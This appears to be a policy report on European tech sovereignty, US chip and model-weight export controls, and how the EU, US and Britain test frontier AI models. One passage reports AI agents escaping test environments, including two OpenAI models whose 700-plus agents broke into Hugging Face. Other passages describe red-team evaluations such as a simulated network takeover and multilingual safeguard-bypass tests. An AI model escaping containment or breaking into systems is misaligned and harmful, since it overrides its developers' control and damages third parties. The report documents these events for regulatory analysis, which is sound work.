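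The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, makes a related argument. It thinks Europe probably cannot build its own frontier models soon enough to matter for current policy. It proposes that Europe instead host so much of the computing infrastructure that foreign partners would suffer real harm if they cut Europe off.

EuroStack calls this a deeper form of dependence and says any promise of access would probably not survive an executive order. It argues that Europeans have the money and skill to build data centres themselves but lack the assured demand that American cloud companies get from their existing customers.

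The June order gives EuroStack some support, since Washington imposed it despite the cost to an American company. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and the losses may have helped to end them. Data centres on European soil would have one lasting advantage whoever built them, because the chips would still be there after a cut-off and Europe could run other models on them if the owner or a court allowed it.

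### Protectionism, cost and American retaliation

CERRE argues that the full-stack version is protectionist, because Europe could keep a competitive product in every layer only by shielding chosen companies from foreign rivals. China has tried to control whole stacks by spending huge subsidies and excluding foreign suppliers, at significant cost, and the EU cannot copy those methods. Caffarra replies that her foundation excludes nobody and that no law obliges anyone to buy European. But she also says the foundation's motive is growth and keeping more of the profits in Europe, which is an ordinary argument for industrial policy and doesn't depend on any threat from Washington.

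The charge is weaker against CADA, since only level 4 excludes foreign technology entirely. ICLE still objects that rules on a supplier's origin should separate allies from adversaries, and that CADA separates Europeans from everyone else. That objection is harder to accept since the June order, which did not separate allies from adversaries either. CADA does leave room for allies at level 3, where the Commission could recognise a Japanese or Canadian provider, for instance.

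Cost is the harder objection. A public body that moves to a smaller provider may pay more for fewer functions, and Raconteur warns that the rules could push institutions towards certified providers that cannot handle serious AI work. Bradford also says Europe cannot leave its companies with inferior technology. CEPS argues that doing nothing would cost far more in the long run, but gives no estimate. Sovereignty is easier to defend as insurance than as a route to growth, with Europe paying extra only where losing access would be dangerous. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* finds that the package mostly reduces risk and does less to promote Europe's technological strengths.

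American retaliation is likely, and supporters disagree about how to respond to it. Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) noted on the day of the launch that the plans could further irritate Washington. ECFR expects a backlash and favors concessions where necessary to protect the larger goal. It thinks Europe is unlikely to retaliate because Europe depends on American military protection.

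Bradford thinks concessions invite further demands, and that if Washington gets its way over Google today, it will ask about Apple tomorrow. She would use the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that allows tariffs and limits on services or public contracts in response to economic pressure. The EU has never used it. Her approach is particularly risky in AI because Europe would be confronting its supplier before it had built alternatives.

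### Whether sovereignty would divide the democracies

Amodei's warning against splintering applies to this programme. If Europe spends its limited money copying things the United States already makes, the democracies as a group may get less for their money. Bradford recognises part of the problem, writing that Washington could lose its hold on the chip supply chain if it has a political rift with its allies. She also fears that the general pursuit of technological independence leaves governments trusting each other too little to manage the dangers of AI together.

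Most supporters of sovereignty do not talk as if the rift were complete. Alemanno notes that Canada, Japan and South Korea face the same dependence as Europe and could ally with it. Dada wants these "middle powers" to pool what they control, from Dutch lithography to South Korean memory chips, to negotiate with Washington. Some supporters are less conciliatory, including David Cormand, a French Green in the European Parliament, who described the contest with the United States as a fight to the death with no room for compromise.

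Such a group could bring the democracies closer, because members with something to withhold would be harder to ignore than the six governments that learned of the June order when everyone else did. But it could also become a second bloc with its own export restrictions. If the Netherlands and South Korea ever withheld chipmaking machines or memory chips to win access to a model, American companies could not build the next one, and only China would be sure to benefit.

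## Export controls on chips and model weights among allies

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule to ration AI chips among friendly countries. The rule would have let companies in ten EU member states buy as many chips as they wanted, while those in the other 17 would have faced limits. The Trump administration never enforced it, and in November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced it with a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

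### Eighteen partners and a quota for everyone else

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer had its headquarters. BIS measured the chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is based on how many calculations a chip can do per second and the bit length of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so dividing a TPP limit by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

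The rule divided the world into three groups. The first contained the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Ten of these are EU members (Law Society of Ireland, *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*). Companies from these countries could buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. At the other extreme, BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

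All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle group. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War. Each country could import up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through the end of 2027. Washington could double that limit for a government that gave it security assurances. A single customer could also buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

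A data-centre company in the middle group could be exempted from the national quota by passing a detailed security review. By 2027 it could have had about 320,000 H100s in one country, more than six times that country's standard quota. BIS chose this limit to keep such companies about a year behind the computing clusters that the most advanced models would need. A Polish company that passed the review would therefore still have had to stay behind the frontier, unlike a German competitor.

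BIS chose the 18 partners based on whether their governments had measures to stop advanced technology from leaking and whether their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. The criteria did not include the EU's trade rules, which let goods move freely between member states. Buyers in partner countries such as France had to certify that they would not pass their chips to a company outside the favoured countries, so a Swedish cloud company that wanted to sell its servers to an Estonian customer would have needed American permission. A Polish company could not have avoided the restrictions by opening a data centre in Berlin, because its headquarters would still have been in Poland.

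Large cloud companies would also have had a reason to build elsewhere. An approved operator from a favoured country could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside that group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. Estonia's quota of 50,000 H100s was probably more than local companies could have used by 2027. The greater harm was to investment, since nobody knew what the quota would be after 2027.

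The US rule on chip exports drew objections from European allies. The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in a joint statement published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In another joint statement, European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said it was in America's own interest for the EU to buy chips "without limitations". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the European technology industry's lobby, told the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the US and Europe could win the technology race only together. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called the rule probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI.

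The rule also introduced the first general American control on model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that it covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. BIS would normally have approved licences for the 18 partners and refused them for everyone else. BIS was worried about theft, because stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly. The rule exempted open-weight models and placed no new limits on using closed models over the internet. The June 2026 order to Anthropic went much further by stopping foreigners from using the models at all.

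On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had both protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That August, the EU and the United States agreed that the EU would buy large quantities of American AI chips and adopt security requirements, while the United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *USEU Trade Framework Includes Export Control Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said American officials wanted to be sure that the chips "will stay in Europe", and added that European buyers were ready for such safeguards. Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers* relayed an interpretation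 of the deal as a promise to keep the chips from China, though the text does not name China.

### The November 2026 rule

Since November 2023, Chinese companies have needed a licence to buy the best American chips, even for their foreign offices, but they could rent time on chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as demand in China fell, National Law Review reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the cloud as the easiest way around a ban on physical exports.

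The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

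A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit.

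| Nvidia hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low. When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it estimated that a cluster one generation behind the frontier would have about 4.3 billion TPP by the end of 2026. The new limit is less than 0.3 percent of that, so it will cover Chinese companies that rent chips for ordinary business and could never train a frontier model on them. BIS allows one main exception, for systems that only rank or recommend things. Under it, a Chinese online shop could use rented chips to suggest shoes to its customers if the exporter reported the arrangement, but it could not run a chatbot on them.

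BIS also says that an older rule already required a licence when a Chinese company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves, though many did not know the requirement existed. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Act, which would close that gap, in January 2026. It has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule. The June letter to Anthropic raised the same doubt.

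Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. This requirement already applied to about 40 other countries (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026), and the commerce secretary can add more (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

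Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a French or Japanese cloud company needs one to do the same. This gives American companies an advantage over allied ones in some of the fastest-growing markets. Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group.

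Countries can negotiate better terms, as the United Arab Emirates did. In July, BIS moved it into a group of close partners, citing its military partnership with the United States. Emirati government agencies and companies on an approved list can buy advanced chips without a licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The list includes eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

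**Chip designers.** A Chinese company can also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. The rule now requires factories such as TSMC's to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and it gives designers from China and several other countries fewer ways to prove otherwise. According to National Law Review (2026), a factory also needs a licence to ship such a chip to any country if the chip's designer lacks approval or authorisation from BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorised designers. Although Israel is a member of Pax Silica, its companies face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

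The rule formally cancels the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights. An American company no longer faces a possible licence requirement just because it stores a large closed model in Warsaw instead of Berlin. The 18 partners have also lost the published presumption that BIS would approve their licences. BIS can still control a particular model by private letter, as it did in June, and allies cannot look up in advance how BIS would treat them.

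### What a European data-centre operator must check

The BIS remote-access rule does not stop European companies from buying American chips. But an operator in Frankfurt with Chinese customers must know how much computing power they use. It must also know who owns each of its customers, because a German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker counts as Chinese. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that knowing the servers are in a friendly country is no longer enough.

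Operators must count the computing power rented by some customers that no Chinese company owns, such as a Dutch start-up training a model for a Chinese client. They must also add up usage at sites that share work over a network. For example, an operator that rents 400 H100s to a Chinese carmaker in Frankfurt and 400 to a Chinese games studio at a linked site in Amsterdam has passed the limit, although neither customer has done so alone.

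The operator has to keep checking that it is within the limit after the chips arrive. If it later signs a contract that takes its Chinese customers over the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Operators already over the limit when the rule appeared have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

Chip suppliers must collect evidence of these checks from the operator and be able to show it to BIS. If an operator refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. A European company that keeps its customer information confidential could therefore lose its supply of chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to start by reviewing their customers for ownership or control by restricted countries. Nvidia has itself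 demanded that at least 51 percent of an operator's business come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

A European operator has reason to think this unfair. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new limit. American companies do have to obey it at their data centres in Europe. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS has also warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them or lowering their status under the export rules.

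### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The United States depends on its allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, since ASML is Dutch and several other important suppliers, including Tokyo Electron and Nikon, are Japanese. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules, though both were responding to American concerns about it.

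Allies could either control exports themselves or have the United States do it for them. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over certain foreign lithography machines used to make advanced chips if they contained any controlled American parts, however few. It exempted exports from countries with an equivalent control, according to Mondaq. The Dutch government could therefore keep making the licensing decisions for ASML's machines by adopting rules that Washington accepted. In 2024 it took over licensing for two DUV models from Washington in this way.

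In December 2024 American officials also rewarded cooperation by exempting countries such as Japan and the Netherlands from some American controls if their own rules matched, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The same package added 140 companies and other organisations to a trade blacklist, most of them Chinese but some Japanese or South Korean.

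The research firm Rhodium Group observed in *All In* that American officials were counting on their partners to eventually stop resisting. They were partly right, since the Dutch and Japanese governments both adopted controls. But the Dutch government has rejected the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to tighten controls on ASML's exports, IO+ reported this year. Limits on maintenance could become the most painful issue, because Chinese factories depend on ASML's engineers. If the engineers stopped coming, ASML would lose service income, and the Netherlands could face Chinese retaliation, as it did over Nexperia.

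The Trump administration has also made it harder to defend its request that allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Since January 2026 it has considered licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company can ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it sells to American customers. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should give up sales of machines to stop China making chips that Nvidia can get a licence to sell there.

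### What the companies and European governments want

Amodei, Altman, Nvidia and European governments all want European companies to have easy access to American chips. They disagree mainly over China and over the conditions for allies.

Amodei supported the Diffusion Rule in 2025, although it put most EU members in the middle group. The coalition he now proposes would let all its members trade chips freely and would deny chips to China. The November rule partly does what he wants, since it targets the rented computing power that Anthropic blames for part of China's progress. But the rule sets separate licensing terms for American and allied companies in Singapore, which his coalition would not do.

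Altman's plan to reserve access for those who follow his forum's rules is compatible with tight controls on China, but OpenAI also gains from being able to build data centres abroad. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, is on the approved list for the Emirates.

Nvidia has argued for selling to almost everyone. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November, called the export controls a "failure" in May 2025 because they gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Capacity's *Nvidia CEO*. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* reports that he said in an interview this autumn that the United States had made a mistake that would be "hard to unwind". Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion in the three months to late July, about 8 percent of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen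 Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). China's share was once about 26 percent.

The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, over possible chip smuggling. Nobody has accused Nvidia of illegal sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the most influential opponent of chip controls, which Congress is preparing to tighten.

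European governments want to buy chips without quotas and are willing to help prevent them from being diverted. Virkkunen said in January 2025 that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". She used nearly the same words after the Anthropic order in June 2026, when the Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Dutch government also wants to keep deciding for itself what ASML may sell, an interest most of the others lack.

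### Do controls work only when allies join?

Supporters of a coalition often say that export controls fail unless allies take part. A clean test would be a control that failed when the United States acted alone and worked better after its allies joined, with little else changing at the same time. No such case exists, but controls on chips and on chipmaking machines each provide some evidence.

For chips, the shift to Southeast Asia suggests that banning direct sales is not enough, but it does not prove that Washington needed Malaysia or Singapore to agree to anything. Washington has responded by extending its own rules to data centres there. If Chinese companies now lose access while those governments do little, that will be evidence against the claim that allies are necessary. The claim will be stronger if chips start flowing to countries not on the list, or if local officials ignore false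 customer records. BIS's new monthly reports may help show which is happening, but they cover only American-owned buyers in the five countries, so data centres with local or Chinese owners will be harder to track.

Chipmaking machines provide better evidence that allies matter. The Dutch government has never let ASML send an EUV machine to China, but China bought many of the older DUV machines before the Dutch and Japanese licences began in 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how, in September of that year, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, far more advanced than the 14- to 16-nanometre level at which American controls began. China made this progress with the machines it could get, but it has struggled to make AI chips in large numbers without the others, if the low estimate of Huawei's output in Anthropic's policy paper is right.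 However, Anthropic wants tighter controls, and limited supplies of memory also hold Huawei back.

Some of the failures had little to do with allies. CSIS found that American officials had underestimated how far a company could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. They had also relied too heavily on a limit on the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could evade by understating the speed or selling chips with adjustable settings. Until October 2023, Nvidia legally sold China slightly slower chips that BIS called "nearly comparable" for training AI models, and no Dutch or Japanese rule could have fixed that gap in the American controls.

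A March 2025 CSIS report on American allies' export controls, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that China's AI industry remained competitive with America's despite the controls. This is a good reason not to expect too much of them, but it doesn't show how strong the industry would have been with unlimited chips. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that the newer policy of selling H200s to China will help Chinese companies develop better frontier models. If so, Washington may now be weakening the controls more than any ally is.

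Huang argues that a ban encourages Chinese companies to make their own chips. This objection would apply even if every ally joined, and a complete ban might encourage them more. Comparing Chinese toolmakers across types of equipment is one way to test this. If they advance fastest where American, Dutch and Japanese controls all apply, that would support his argument about the long run. If they remain furthest behind there, as they still appear to be in EUV lithography, the joint controls are providing the time that Amodei wants.

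## Who tests the models and whose results count

British and American officials both tried to break the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. The European Commission had far less access to Anthropic's strongest models. A month earlier, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to give it access to Mythos, and it was unclear which EU body would examine the models, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

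The EU has stronger legal powers than the US or Britain. Since August it has been able to compel a developer to give its experts access to a model. The American government relies on voluntary agreements, with export controls in reserve, and the British government depends on the companies' consent.

### What European law requires

The AI Act imposes extra duties on makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. A company can expect its model to fall into this group if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51*. This threshold is a tenth of the limit in the abandoned American control on model weights. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of 60 independent scientists. Computing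 power is only a rough guide to danger, so the Commission may change the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

The developer does the first round of testing. Its duties, reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, include evaluating the model with up-to-date methods, attacking it to find weaknesses, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details of the EU AI Act, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. Signatories must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people.

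Signatories must also bring in independent testers. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests, and testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A team testing whether a model can hack could therefore spend four weeks with a version that doesn't refuse hacking requests. The company may not store or analyse the test runs without the testers' permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the same tests.

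A company can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and cannot find a qualified team. The exception for failed searches could be widely used, because few organisations can run these tests. The European Commission has been consulting experts on what should qualify an evaluator.

The company chooses its own testers. It must send a report by the day of release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it does not need the office's approval to release the model. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days late. It can also black out passages that national security law requires it to keep secret, which for an American company could include the results of the US government's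 classified tests.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties if they sell in the EU, but must find another way to show that they meet them.

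### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials intend to start with informal talks and use these powers if the talks fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

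*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets EU officials ask for a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure it runs on, up to everything the company's own employees can see. They can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch them work. They can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether those experts have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months.

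The same regulation gives the Commission the closest thing it has to a veto. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. A company that had followed every rule could therefore still release a model that worried officials.

This summer's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left these powers in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect powers over the makers of general-purpose models.

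The Commission had not announced a formal case against any model developer by early December. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered security, the use of outside testers, monitoring of models after release, copyright and training data.

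In early November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. In one case, two OpenAI models produced more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

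Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies.

A case would test how early the Act applies. The escapes happened during internal testing, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Under that reading, the Commission would have the least authority in the weeks when American and British testers usually see a model.

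It also has few people to do the work. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety when Virkkunen described its resources before August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, such as how much computing power they used.

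### American testing by agreement

No US federal law requires companies to have their frontier models tested. CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, works through agreements with individual developers. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The agreements cover testing before and after release. Companies may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that CAISI can measure what a model can do if someone bypasses its safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reported.

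Trump's June executive order added separate, voluntary classified tests for models that the NSA considers strong at hacking. The administration has kept the framework private, so European regulators cannot compare its thresholds with those in the AI Act.

The government can also pull a model without first resolving disagreements over test results, as Lutnick did with Fable 5 in June. Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to join an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day.

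Anthropic has been circulating a milder draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

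In June, Amodei's essay proposed allowing private testers only if the government authorised and inspected them. Under the October draft, a developer could apparently rely on testers whom no official had approved. A court hearing would protect companies from another improvised order like Lutnick's. But it is difficult to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, especially when the evidence comes from a laboratory test.

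None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, will then decide which proposals to take up.

### British testing by consent

Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and it cannot delay or forbid a release. Companies give it access because its staff find problems the companies want to fix and because a government test reassures customers. The institute publishes much of its work, so governments without their own testing teams can read the results.

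In one such test, in April 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series, to take control of a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to a full takeover, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

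The simulated network had no defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. The comparison between the two models is more dependable because both faced the same network.

| | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers testing | More than 10<sup>25</sup> training calculations, or a Commission decision | An agreement with CAISI, or the NSA's view of a model's hacking skills | An agreement with AISI |
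| Who tests | The company and outside testers it chooses; the AI Office can do its own tests | CAISI and security agencies | AISI |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
| What government testers can see | Anything up to source code and weights, on formal request | What the company offers, sometimes without safeguards | What the company offers |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, for an urgent risk and an apparent breach of the Act | Not under the testing agreements, but it has used export controls | No |

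### One model in three capitals

Suppose a San Francisco company has built a model called Heron. The company has signed the European Code, joined the American framework and agreed to work with AISI. About 30 days before the planned release, it gives Heron to American officials. The NSA secretly tests Heron's hacking ability, and CAISI examines whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

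AISI runs its own simulated network attack in the same weeks and tries to get around Heron's safeguards. The company also needs independent testers for Brussels, so it hires a private laboratory and gives it 20 business days to examine the four risks in the Code. The AI Office receives the report on the day of release. It can begin its own evaluation if it finds the information insufficient or wants to investigate a systemic risk.

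By then the company, the American government, AISI and the private laboratory have all measured Heron's hacking skills. Several have also tested its biological knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks. If the outside testers work at the same time, they take about a month. If the company waited for the American government to finish before letting the laboratory start, those two rounds alone would take nearly two months. Each team also needs access to a version with weak safeguards, which is the one the company least wants stolen.

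Some of the testing is not duplicated. The Code requires an examination of whether Heron could manipulate large numbers of people, and in this example only the company and its laboratory carry one out. The NSA's classified tests have no European counterpart. Even a complete agreement to share results would therefore still leave more than one test to run.

Even without a treaty, the company could avoid repeating one set of tests. The Code requires outside testers to have relevant expertise and good information security and to promise to protect commercial secrets. Those conditions don't exclude a foreign government's institute. If the AI Office accepted AISI's findings on hacking, the private laboratory could concentrate on the other risks. American results would be harder to use because the most important ones are classified.

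### The international network and its joint tests

The testing institutes already have a place to compare methods. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. At the end of 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the American institute had done earlier that year. The network has no power to demand access to a model or to certify one. Its members share techniques and try out the same kind of test in joint exercises.

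Joint testing began with a pilot in late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests on Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. Singapore then led a larger exercise in early 2025 to test whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part.

The teams tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property theft and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers, so the teams could compare the two sets of grades.

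The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the gaps depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so a difference in scores could come from the grader as well as the model. The teams recommended translations that fit the local culture, more thorough checks of AI graders' instructions, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

The exercise was designed to compare languages and graders. It did not have several institutes repeat an identical test, so it produced no single figure for how far two institutes would disagree about the same model. But it gives a regulator in Paris good reason to hesitate before accepting a score from English-language tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in French, and an English-speaking institute might never find out.

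A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on problems with the tests than on the scores. That was sensible at such an early stage, but it means the network has so far done more to improve testing methods than to produce results a regulator could act on.

### What mutual recognition would require

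Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's tests as meeting its own requirements. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator first assessed each EU country's inspectors, finishing in 2019. It can now usually rely on a Spanish report instead of sending an inspector to Spain.

Governments would need comparable methods to do the same for AI. Two institutes can give a model the same hacking task and get different scores because one allowed it more attempts or better tools. The Code already asks companies to record how they ran each test and to include at least five random samples of the model's answers. If CAISI and AISI kept similar records, a reader in another country could judge how hard the testers had tried.

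Each side would also have to trust that the other's testers are independent. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter to Anthropic. European officials could reasonably worry that political instructions might influence what CAISI tests or publishes. They would also object that American tests focus on national security and leave out risks that European law covers, such as manipulation.

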